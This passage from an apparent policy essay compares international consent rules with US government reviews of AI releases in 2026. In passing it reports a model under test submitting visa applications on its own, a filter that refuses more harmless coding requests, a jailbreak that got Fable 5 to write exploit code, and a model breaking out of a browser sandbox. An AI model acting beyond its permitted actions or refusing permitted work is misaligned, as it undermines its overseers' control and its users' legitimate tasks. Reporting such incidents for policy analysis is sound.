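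The importing state has 90 days from receiving the notice to acknowledge it in writing and to choose between its own national procedure and the protocol's. Under the protocol's procedure, it must also tell the exporter within those 90 days whether to wait for written consent. If the exporter must wait, the importing state has 270 days from receiving the notice to approve the import, approve it with conditions, prohibit it, ask for more information or extend the deadline. It must give reasons for anything other than unconditional consent.

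If the importing state misses either deadline, its silence does not count as consent. This protects a country with a small, overloaded biosafety office, since an exporter gains nothing by sending a notice and hoping that nobody reads it. But the protocol also lets the importing state tell the exporter that a particular shipment may go ahead after at least 90 days without written consent. Letting the party at risk choose between these rules seems better than fixing one rule for everyone, at least where that party is easy to identify.

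The importing state can postpone the 270-day deadline. Time it spends waiting for further information doesn't count, so if it asks on day 200 for a missing field trial and the exporter takes 100 days to supply it, the deadline moves to day 370. The state can also extend the period by any length it specifies. Under the protocol, an exporter may therefore wait for years without a refusal that it could challenge. De Mooy's default release for AI models would prevent this, but it would put the risk of a late review on everyone other than the developer.

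A state may also refuse an organism to avoid potential harm, even when there is scientific uncertainty about how much harm it could do. The state can review its decision at any time in light of new scientific information.

The exemptions take up much of the protocol's early articles:

- The protocol doesn't apply to medicines for humans that other international agreements or organisations cover.
- The consent procedure doesn't apply to organisms passing through a country, or to those going into contained use, such as a closed laboratory that meets the importing state's standards.
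- Organisms for food, animal feed or processing follow a lighter procedure. A state that approves one for domestic use must tell the others within 15 days, and each can then regulate imports under its own law.
- The member states can jointly exempt organisms that they consider unlikely to do harm.

The third exemption depends on how the buyer intends to use the product. A shipment of modified maize needs advance agreement if it is meant for planting but not if it is meant for cattle feed, even though some of the feed grain could grow if a farmer planted it. An AI rule that exempted weights released "for research" would leave a bigger gap, because anyone who downloads them can use them for something else.

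There is little evidence on how well the procedure worked in its early years. The protocol requires a review at least every five years, and the first was due in 2008. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *Analysis of Information on the Status of Implementation of the Protocol* records that the member states then decided they had too little practical experience for an effective assessment.

### Asilomar: scientists who stopped themselves

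The three treaties bind states. In the early 1970s, a group of biologists with no treaty to invoke asked their own profession to stop experiments with recombinant DNA, a new technique for joining DNA from different organisms and copying it inside bacteria. Some of them worried that a modified gut bacterium might escape from a laboratory and spread disease.

In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford University and ten colleagues published a letter in *Science*, "Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules". They asked scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally carry, and the other would join DNA from animal viruses, including cancer viruses, to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. They asked for caution, but not a pause, in putting other animal DNA into bacteria. They also asked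 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, to consider setting up a committee on the hazards and issuing guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year. Unlike the 1949 promise over Lake Lanoux, the pause had a narrow scope and a date for discussing its future.

About 150 people attended the meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions matched to the estimated risk. These included sealed laboratories for the more dangerous experiments and weakened strains of bacteria that would struggle to survive outside the laboratory. They kept a few experiments off limits, including copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The pause had lasted about seven months. By most accounts laboratories kept to it, though nobody inspected them.

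Most of the participants were molecular biologists, many of whom wanted to use the technique. The organisers also invited a few lawyers and some journalists, but no representatives of the technicians who would handle the bacteria or of the people who lived near the laboratories. They kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the main agenda. Senator Edward Kennedy complained that the scientists were making public policy in private. His criticism is fair about who attended, but it applies less to the pause itself, since stopping the work imposed no new risk on the people left out. They had more reason to object when the same group decided how the work should restart.

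Some of those people soon took part in the decision through local government. In the summer of 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, where Harvard planned a new laboratory for the work, halted the riskier experiments for several months while a board of residents studied them. The board recommended letting the experiments continue under the federal guidelines with some additions, and the city wrote this recommendation into law in 1977. The residents had no background in the subject but reached a usable decision in a few months, which is some evidence against leaving such questions to specialists.

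The NIH had issued the federal guidelines in June 1976, almost two years after the letter. It drew heavily on the conclusions from Asilomar and made compliance a condition of its grants. A university biologist who had followed the 1974 request out of conscience or fear of colleagues' disapproval now risked losing research money for breaking the guidelines. Private companies without federal grants did not have to comply, but many did.

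The new condition did not prevent every breach. In 1977 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, admitted that they had used a carrier for the rat insulin gene before the NIH had certified it, and said they had destroyed the resulting material. In 1981 the NIH withdrew funding from Martin Cline, a doctor in Los Angeles who had tried gene therapy on patients in Israel and Italy without the required approval. The rules still applied to his work abroad because he had American grants.

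### SCoPEx: an objection nobody had asked for

The Saami, an Indigenous people of northern Europe, had less recourse when Harvard researchers planned a balloon flight over northern Sweden than the people left out in Cambridge, who could turn to their city council. The flight was part of the Stratospheric Controlled Perturbation Experiment (SCoPEx), a project to study whether particles high in the atmosphere could cool the Earth by reflecting sunlight. The Harvard Crimson (2021) reported that the first flight, planned for June 2021 from Kiruna, would only have tested the equipment, without releasing any particles.

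According to *An Indigenous Group's Objection to Geoengineering Spurs a Debate About Social Justice*, the researchers and their advisory committee planned to invite opinions from the public in Sweden and elsewhere once the tests with particles began. This timing is sensible if consultation is about physical danger, since a balloon carrying instruments poses very little. But the Saami Council objected to the technology itself. In late February 2021, it and Swedish environmental groups warned the advisory committee of possible catastrophic consequences in the *Open letter requesting cancellation of plans for geoengineering related test flights*. For the council, the equipment test was already a step towards using the particles, so a consultation after it would have come too late.

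The council had no legal power to stop the flight. A campaign group argued, in Geoengineering Monitor's *Widespread opposition to solar geoengineering halts test flight*, that the project violated the Saami right to free, prior and informed consent under a United Nations declaration, but that declaration isn't a binding treaty. The Swedish Space Corporation, which was going to conduct the flight, could stop it. At the end of March it announced that, after talking to experts, stakeholders and the advisory committee, it had decided "in agreement with Harvard" not to fly that summer. The Saami Council's *Support the Indigenous peoples voices call on Harvard* also describes a joint decision, and mentions that the council had written to three Swedish ministries.

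Harvard's team then moved its public consultation ahead of any further test. According to Geoengineering Monitor, the advisory committee announced "listening-based engagement activities" in Sweden. It isn't clear what these could have achieved. The council had already written that no reasons could justify the project in Sweden or anywhere else, and its allies maintained that consultation couldn't resolve the risks. Like Spain's delegation in 1956, the council and its allies rejected every version of the plan, so better terms would have done little to win their consent. Harvard ended the project in March 2024 without any flights.

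Supporters of the research can reasonably complain that a harmless equipment test was stopped because of an objection about something else. But the researchers had chosen to let others speak only after the first flight. An AI developer can be criticized for the same reason if it consults only about publishing its weights, when it has already sold access for a year and promised investors an open model.

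### The five cases compared

| Case | Trigger | Party asked | Time allowed | Effect of silence | Effect of refusal | Record of compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lake Lanoux | Works that might change a shared river | The neighbouring state | No fixed period; France set three months in 1955 | Not stated | No veto, but the builder must weigh the objection in good faith | Arbitrators found that France had complied |
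| Espoo | A listed activity likely to cause significant harm across a border | The affected state and its public | A reasonable time, set in the notice; the states agree the consultation period | The state loses its part in the process | The acting state may proceed, with reasons | Members found Ukraine in breach in 2008 |
| Cartagena | First import of a modified organism for release into the environment | The importing state | 90 days to acknowledge, 270 to decide, with extensions | No consent, unless the state has chosen otherwise | The exporter may not send it | Too little experience to judge in 2008 |
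| Asilomar | Two kinds of experiment in 1974; a wider range from 1976 | Invited scientists, then the NIH | About seven months from letter to meeting | No rule in 1974 | None in 1974; loss of grants from 1976 | Laboratories mostly kept the pause; a few later broke the guidelines |
| SCoPEx | None; the Saami Council objected to a planned flight | Nobody in time for the first flight | None | The flight would probably have gone ahead | No legal effect, but the operator cancelled | No rule to keep |

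The first three rules had force because states backed them. Spain could take France to arbitration because both had signed an arbitration treaty in 1929. Under the Espoo Convention, the acting state can make a builder wait because the builder needs a permit from that state. Cartagena relies on customs officers, who can stop a sack of seed at the border but can't stop a download. A government could more easily keep a foreign developer from selling paid access to its residents. A rule modelled on Cartagena would therefore work better for paid access, which a developer can already withdraw, than for open weights, where refusal matters most.

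Much of American academic biology depended on federal grants, so the NIH could make following the Asilomar recommendations a condition of funding without a new law. AI developers funded by investors and customers have no comparable funder. The earlier pause also depended on a small profession in which few laboratories had the technique and the leading researchers knew one another. A biologist who waited seven months risked losing a discovery to a colleague, but such a loss seldom closes a laboratory. The invented developer and its four rivals are an even smaller group, but their customers can switch to whichever of them doesn't pause.

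SCoPEx stopped because its researchers relied on an outside company to fly the balloon, and that company listened to people the researchers had not yet consulted. By contrast, an AI developer with its own computers can publish its model's weights without relying on an outside company.

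## How the United States reviewed AI releases in 2026

Between April and December 2026, the US government intervened in three releases by Anthropic and OpenAI, set up a voluntary review scheme and collected promises from six technology companies. The government published the executive order behind the scheme, and Anthropic published its own account of one intervention. Much of the other public information comes from journalists quoting unnamed officials.

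### Project Glasswing and the 70 extra companies

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April and gave it only to partners it had chosen itself, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The coalition had eleven large technology companies, including Apple and Amazon's cloud business, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree*. Fortune (2026) also names the bank JPMorgan Chase. Anthropic hoped the partners would secure critical software against the damage such a model could do. No rule required Anthropic to limit the release.

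In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. But by mid-April the White House was discussing how federal agencies could use Anthropic's model Mythos Preview, Axios reported in *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026).

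At the end of April, Anthropic wanted to give about 70 more companies access to Mythos, which roughly 50 organisations already had. The White House told Anthropic that it opposed the plan. The Wall Street Journal first reported this, and an unnamed official confirmed it to Bloomberg, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Neither report mentions a legal order.

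Officials reportedly worried about security, because the model can find and exploit software flaws, and about computing capacity. The Decoder reports that David Sacks, the president's AI adviser, and other officials thought Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, and that more users might limit the government's own access. Anthropic replied that "compute is not a constraint" and that it was discussing additional parties with the government, according to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026). Anthropic did not deny that the White House had objected.

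Concern about supply is a poor reason to keep the model from other defenders. A government that reviews a release and also wants to use the model has a conflict of interest, and outsiders can't tell which of the two reasons decided the matter. The conflict persisted. *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, describes a 5 June memorandum in which President Trump told national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models broadly available to the agencies' own staff.

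### Section 3 of the executive order, clause by clause

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). Section 3, which deals with releases, gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to carry out clauses (a) and (b).

Clause (a) requires a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The director of the NSA, after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be at these operations to count as a "covered frontier model". Only this ability counts, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was bad at hacking would not be covered. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so developers have no right to see the threshold or their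 own models' scores.

Clause (b) describes a voluntary framework, which the agencies should design with AI developers. Under it a developer could do three things:

- It could ask the government whether a model still under development is covered.
- It could give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
- It could work with the government to choose the trusted partners who get early access.

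The 30 days come before the release to partners, which may be long before the public release. News reports often overlook this distinction, as when CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* describes the order as asking for previews before public release. If a developer plans to give a model to ten banks on 1 September and to everyone on 1 November, the government could start its tests on 2 August, 91 days before the public release. But the order sets no minimum time between the two releases, so the developer could also release the model to everyone on 2 September, leaving the banks one day to repair their systems.

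Thirty days is a maximum, so a developer that handed over its model the day before its partners received it would still fit the clause. Clause (b) fits poorly when a developer has no partner stage, as with the invented developer that wants to sell access to anyone who pays, because there is no date from which to count back.

The order also sets no rules for what happens after the tests. The government doesn't have to reply, and the developer doesn't have to wait for a reply or act on one. The hypothetical developer can't tell from the order whether success in 3 of 10 runs makes its model covered, but it could ask.

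Under clause (c), nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing, publishing, releasing or distributing AI models. This limit applies only to section 3, and section 5 preserves the powers agencies have under other laws. Section 5 also provides that the order creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer whose review took 60 days could not sue under the order over the delay.

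The arrangement resembles Project Glasswing with a government step added at the start. Anthropic later wrote that it had worked closely with officials while they developed the order's approach. The main change is who picks the partners, whom Anthropic alone had chosen in April.

The Congressional Research Service pointed out that a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, the definition of a covered model was too narrow, or the review was too short to find the risk. The government soon showed that it didn't have to rely on the scheme.

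### The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 suspension

On 9 June, a week after the order, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model with different safeguards. Press reports often confuse them with each other or with the April model. For instance, Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump Administration Veers from the Rule of Law* calls the restricted models "Fable 5 and Mythos" and then recounts the history of Mythos Preview.

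| Model | Released | Who could use it | Named in the June directive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 7 April | Glasswing partners and some government agencies | No |
| Mythos 5 | 9 June | A small number of Glasswing partners, with fewer safeguards | Yes |
| Fable 5 | 9 June | The general public, with strong safeguards | Yes |

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, in or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic published its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) the same day. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The Atlantic Council reported that Anthropic had as little as 90 minutes to comply.

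Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. Its legal basis was export control. In ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department and White House official, explained that Commerce used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that in this case imposed export rules on a single company. American law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export, so the letter could apply to Anthropic's foreign staff in the United States. Some of the letter's details were not yet public when McGuire spoke.

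Commerce's actions complied with the letter of the executive order because they relied on powers the order had not changed. But they were in tension with the order's disclaimer, issued only ten days earlier, of any licence requirement.

#### The stated reasons

Anthropic said the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. The company believed officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets round a model's safeguards. It had received only verbal evidence, and described the technique as essentially asking Fable 5 to read a particular set of code and fix any flaws. According to the Atlantic Council, an unnamed senior official told Politico that the government had pleaded with Anthropic for hours to cooperate and used export controls only as "a last resort".

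Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, gives a fuller account. Researchers at Amazon, itself a Glasswing partner, had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code that demonstrated how to exploit one. Anthropic's first statement had not mentioned the exploit code. The company then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit demonstration.

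Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but more than 100 cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce Department's own testing centre, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), agreed that both the old and the new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. On the public evidence, the jailbreak did not justify switching off a model that Anthropic had made available to hundreds of millions of people. The government may have known more than it disclosed, but outsiders cannot check this.

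The government also had an earlier chance to object. In the weeks before the launch, the government, Britain's AI Security Institute, private testers and Anthropic's own teams together spent thousands of hours trying to break Fable 5's safeguards. No tester found a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. But the joint testing did not settle how serious a later jailbreak would have to be before the government pulled the model.

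Anthropic has since proposed settling this with a score for jailbreaks, which it is drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The score would depend on four factors: how far the technique takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily an attacker could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first factor, because weaker models could do the same, but perhaps high on ease of use, because the request was simple. A useful score would therefore need a rule for combining the four factors, and the companies drafting it would prefer a rule that rarely led to a shutdown.

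#### How the suspension ended

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July. Sources disagree about the length of the episode because the controls lasted 18 days but the public was without Fable 5 for 19.

In return for the lifting of the controls, Anthropic trained a new automated filter that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99 per cent of cases but also causes it to refuse harmless coding requests more often. In his letter lifting the controls, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the company had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained available only to approved American organisations. The government negotiated these terms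 in private and, unlike with many export restrictions, published no explanation in the Federal Register that the next company could consult.

The halt also hurt defenders. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* reports that companies with early access had been using the restricted models to look for weaknesses in their own systems, and that one security adviser said the halt would cut this work short. Anthropic could have kept serving its American customers if it had been able to verify nationality. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they need such checks.

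### The limited rollout of GPT-5.6

Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reported on 1 July that the government had asked, rather than ordered, OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. De Mooy writes that the restricted rollout lasted two weeks, and that nobody had defined when the review period began, what would justify extending it or what would happen when it ended. She sees no legal basis for the government's informal reviews that summer, only government pressure and the companies' likely calculation that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

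OpenAI could in principle have refused. If the request came after 12 June, as the dates suggest, the company had just seen the Commerce Department take a rival's main product offline with one letter. It may also have thought a gradual rollout sensible, as Anthropic had, unprompted, in April. Either fear or its own judgment could have led OpenAI to restrict access for those two weeks, so the episode is weak evidence that it acted out of fear.

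By early August roughly 100 organisations had been approved for early access, but the government had not published how organisations qualified. A bank on the list could repair its systems weeks before a competitor that was not on it. De Mooy argues that researchers, smaller firms and civil society groups will never have the standing to negotiate a place.

### A framework that few people have read

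The agencies finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. A White House official confirmed this to CBS News two days later but gave no details. Officials briefed companies on 4 August. Before the briefing, Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not yet seen the details, and that the framework would probably mirror the tests already under way.

The order had told the agencies to design the framework with developers. The companies may well have shaped it through those earlier tests, but showing them the details for the first time after the text was final would not meet the British courts' requirement that consultation happen while a proposal is still being formed. Unlike developers that had never taken part in a government review, Anthropic and OpenAI had that experience to draw on.

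By 5 August, the White House had said it would keep the framework secret, according to De Mooy. In September, more than 25 organisations from the left and right, led by Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish it. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, and on 13 October, when Conner listed the questions it left open, including whether a developer that joins may also share its model with foreign governments.

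The coalition's complaint was partly about competition. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House had previewed the framework to selected companies and largely left out smaller and open-source developers. A company that knows the tests can schedule them into its launch and tell customers that its model passed, while other companies have to decide whether to join a scheme they haven't read.

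Being left out probably does most small developers little immediate harm, because their models are unlikely to come near a threshold meant for the most capable systems. Leaving out open-source developers is the more serious mistake, because they publish weights and so a review before release matters most for them.

### The September accord and its December deadlines

On 29 September, Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The name reflects an order issued that day, which told federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* describes the accord as a four-point plan focused on independent audits and internal controls.

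The commitments are voluntary, but they could still matter in court. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that voluntary promises can shape what people regard as reasonable conduct, even for companies that didn't sign. A judge deciding whether a developer had been careless might ask why it had no outside auditor when six of its competitors had promised to hire one.

On 4 October, Trump put the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission in charge of a new AI task force (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). After an Anthropic model under test submitted visa applications, the task force told AI companies to report and immediately fix any rogue behaviour by their products, according to a 13 October report (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force had not yet formally adopted its charter, which followed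 two or three days later. The directive covers reporting after something has gone wrong, so it doesn't give anyone a say before a release.

On 3 December the task force met the six signatories and set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* quotes the White House statement:

| Date | What the companies should have done |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team and hired an external auditor to monitor model safety |
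| 31 December 2026 | Announced how they will introduce controls that stop models from entering computer systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance, which they "will aim" to do |

The second entry requires less than it seems to, because the companies must produce only "a roadmap and timeline" by the end of December. That wording comes from *US Tech Companies to Introduce AI Oversight Standards by 2027* (2026), an article by the Russian state outlet Sputnik that quotes this part of the statement at greater length. The companies could meet the deadline with a document and no working controls.

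None of the four deadlines requires a company to tell anyone outside it about a planned release or wait for a response. An auditor might learn of a dangerous launch before the public does, but each company hires its own auditor, and the White House statement doesn't give the auditor power to delay the launch. The hypothetical developer could meet all four deadlines and publish its model's weights the next day.

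### Which duty applied in each case

American officials avoided the word "consent" all year, but in practice they exercised something close to it at least once.

| Case | Legal basis | Formal duty on the developer | Duty in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding partners for Mythos Preview, April | None reported | None | Probably consent |
| Section 3 of the order, from June | Executive order, voluntary | None | Notification with access, for those who join |
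| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Export control | Consent, for foreign users | Consent, for all users, after release |
| GPT-5.6, early summer | None reported | None | Consultation at least, possibly consent |
| The accord, from September | None, voluntary | None | No duty before a release |

The first row relies on anonymous reports that Anthropic never fully confirmed. If Anthropic held back only because the White House objected, then the White House had a veto that wasn't written in any document. If the two sides kept talking and Anthropic remained free to go ahead, as its phrase "collaborative conversations" might suggest, then Anthropic only had a duty to consult.

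The order goes beyond ordinary notification because officials could test the model itself, whereas the Mekong states only exchange documents about a dam. But it falls short of consultation because a developer could give officials full access and then ignore their findings. If the framework is published, it might add a duty to respond.

In the Fable 5 case, the government used a power to refuse, but oddly late. Commerce refused three days after the launch, when customers had already built the model into their work. In the Lake Lanoux dispute, Spain wanted to refuse before the works began. Refusing Fable 5 before 9 June would have delayed Anthropic but had little effect on its customers.

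### The dispute over a licence without rules

The administration says its approach provides protection without slowing the industry. In a fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House rejects what it calls the Biden administration's top-down regulation and promises to deploy "the best and safest tech" rapidly. It also plans to get AI tools for finding software flaws to rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities, which would struggle to negotiate access on their own. Speed matters here because a hospital gains most from such a tool by using it before attackers have an equivalent.

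The fact sheet doesn't explain why the benchmarks must be classified. The reason is probably that a published test would show attackers which skills the government fears most and let developers train their models to score just below the threshold. De Mooy and the Atlantic Council both accept that some technical details should stay secret, but argue that the government can publish the threshold without publishing the test. American export rules for encryption worked this way for decades. Companies could look up the key length that triggered controls, while officials kept their assessment methods classified.

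Critics go further and call the arrangement a licensing system in disguise, which is the point of Conner's title. A company can decline to join the voluntary scheme, but the government can still take its product offline within hours, using unpublished criteria. A prudent company will therefore cooperate, and will bear the burden of a licence without the usual protections, such as known criteria, a deadline, written reasons and an appeal. Four days before the Fable 5 directive, Heath (2026) warned in *AI ‘Regulation’ in the Chokepoint State* that the order rested on broad executive discretion and was an attempt to bypass ordinary rulemaking.

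The evidence for this is suggestive but thin. Commerce could not have been punishing Anthropic for staying out of the scheme, because the scheme didn't exist yet, and the company had let the government test Fable 5 before the launch. The better evidence is that the suspension ended after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to coordinate with the government on future models, which is much of what the voluntary scheme involves. Still, this is only one case, and the company has an unusually bad relationship with the Pentagon. A second export-control order against a developer that had declined to join would make the critics' argument much stronger.

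Anthropic wrote in June that the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and based on technical facts. For such a process, the Atlantic Council suggests that Commerce publish its criteria and restrict a model only after a written finding by CAISI. Before suspending public access to a model, the government would have to find broad, ongoing harm and send the finding to congressional committees within 48 hours. The suspension would end after 30 days unless the government renewed it with new evidence.

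Most of that would improve on what happened in June, but the requirement of ongoing harm is too strict. It would stop the government from acting on a credible warning until somebody had been hurt. The Atlantic Council also warns that companies may stop sharing information with CAISI if what they share can lead to a shutdown, so it wants a threshold for review that doesn't depend on what they volunteer. That would be hard to arrange, because the developer is usually the first to know what its model can do.

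All these proposals, like the June directive, depend on the developer still controlling the model. Anthropic could comply within hours because Fable 5 ran as a hosted service. If Anthropic had published the model's weights, it could not have recalled them.

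## Deciding which releases the rule covers

A consultation rule needs a threshold that a developer can apply to its own plans, which the secret American framework doesn't provide. If the threshold is too low, people will waste time consulting about harmless releases, and if it is too high, dangerous releases will go ahead without consultation.

### Five kinds of threshold

A threshold can depend on training compute, the developer's size, measured capability, expected harm or the form of release. *California SB 53* (2025), the state's law on advanced AI, requires a state department to recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions. The department must consider how early a developer can tell that a definition applies, how simple that judgement is, and whether outsiders can verify it. These tests are also useful for comparing thresholds. The table uses two of them and adds how closely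 each threshold tracks danger.

| Threshold | Can the developer tell before training? | Can outsiders check? | How closely does it track danger? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Yes | Partly, from the chips and power used | Loosely |
| Developer size | Yes | Yes, from company accounts | Barely |
| Measured capability | No | Yes, if they can test the model | Closely, but only for the skills tested |
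| Expected harm | No | Hardly at all | Closely in principle, but estimates vary widely |
| Form of release | Yes, if the plan doesn't change | Yes | It tracks whether the developer can undo the release |

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. American state laws set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, which would take 10,000 chips about 116 days if each performed 10¹⁵ operations a second. A company knows before training starts whether it will need that much. But De Mooy calls compute "a screen, not a definition of risk". Developers can plan a training run to stay just under the threshold, and better methods produce the same abilities with fewer operations. A little extra training at the end can also make a model much more dangerous while hardly changing the total.

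Size thresholds spare small companies paperwork they can't afford. California's fuller duties apply only to developers that, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A new company with billions from investors and no sales would be exempt from those duties, no matter how dangerous its model was. California's legislature acknowledged in the law that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks.

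A capability threshold is based on the abilities people worry about, such as breaking into a network. A developer can tell whether a model crosses the threshold only after training it, and only for the dangers the developer thought to test.

Expected harm is the probability of a bad outcome multiplied by the damage it would do. Suppose one expert thinks a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to an attack that does $1 billion in damage, and another thinks the chance is 1 in 100,000. Their estimates of expected harm are $1 million and $10,000, and no test could settle the disagreement before the release.

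Legislators have twice proposed bans based on an expected-harm threshold. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, a 2024 bill would have prohibited releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harm. The governor vetoed it. According to MultiState's *New York's AI Safety Bill Faces Uncertain Fate*, New York's 2025 bill included a similar ban that would have applied when the developer itself found the risk unreasonable. The amended act no longer contains the ban.

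The form of release determines whether the developer can undo it, but the rule can't depend on form alone, because covering every open-weight release would include thousands of harmless small models.

These thresholds work better together. A developer can tell early on from its model's compute that it will have to test the model. Whether the rule applies can then depend on the test results, and how strict it should be can depend on the form of release.

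### What the laws in force require

The European Union's AI Act begins with capability and uses training compute as a proxy. Article 51 classifies a general-purpose model with "high impact capabilities" as one with systemic risk, which the European Commission explains as a risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. The law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American figure. Under Article 52, the company must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the condition, or of learning that it will.

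California, New York and Illinois have very similar laws. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses California's compute and revenue thresholds. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes SB 315, which closely follows the other two laws but adds yearly independent audits.

| Law | Threshold | What it triggers | Wait before release |
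|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | High-impact capabilities, presumed above 10²⁵ operations; or a Commission decision | Notice to the Commission within two weeks | None in the notice procedure |
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | More than 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties above $500 million in revenue | A public report before or at release | None |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as California | A public report before or at release; a disclosure statement filed with the state | None for review of the model |
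| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Close to California's | A public report before or at release; a yearly outside audit from 2028 | None |

New York comes closest to requiring permission, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a covered model in the state without a current disclosure statement. But the statement lists the company's owners, addresses and contact people, not the model's capabilities. The Illinois audit covers the company's compliance with its own safety framework, not a particular release. The lawyer Jonathan Tam wrote in late 2026 that federal bills requiring evaluations before deployment had not become law.

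A consultation rule could therefore borrow definitions from these laws, but a developer could comply with all of the laws and still release its model at the same time as it publishes its report.

### When a company says it can't rule out the danger

Companies' own frameworks rely more on capability. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two capability levels, High and Critical, for biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI that improves itself. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release, and one at the Critical level also needs them during development. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with legal compliance, says these levels don't depend on legal compute thresholds.

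A model is Critical in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find flaws unknown to the software's makers and write working attacks on them, at every level of severity, in many well-protected critical systems. It is also Critical if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it "cannot rule out" a critical level of cyber capability in GPT-6 Astra, its upcoming model. It had reached that conclusion the night before, from preliminary tests and expert assessments. It paused any internal work with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter security controls, and promised to have government agencies and some safety organisations test the model.

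In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI declared on 1 September that Astra had reached the Critical level. Astra had scored 100 per cent on a test of writing attacks for known software flaws. Those flaws might have been in its training data, so OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recent ones in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. During this test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In tests led by experts, it also broke out of a well-protected browser's security barrier and took full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary user account.

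OpenAI still had to use its judgement, because its definition requires success against "many" systems and its published examples of finding unknown flaws involve only a few. The framework allows for this judgement by treating test results as one part of a broader assessment.

A consultation rule could have applied from 7 August or from 1 September, when OpenAI reached its finding. If reviewers had been given 30 days, they would have finished on 6 September under the earlier date and 1 October under the later one. Starting on 7 August would have let most of the review overlap with OpenAI's own work on safeguards and brought in outsiders before the company had settled its release plan.

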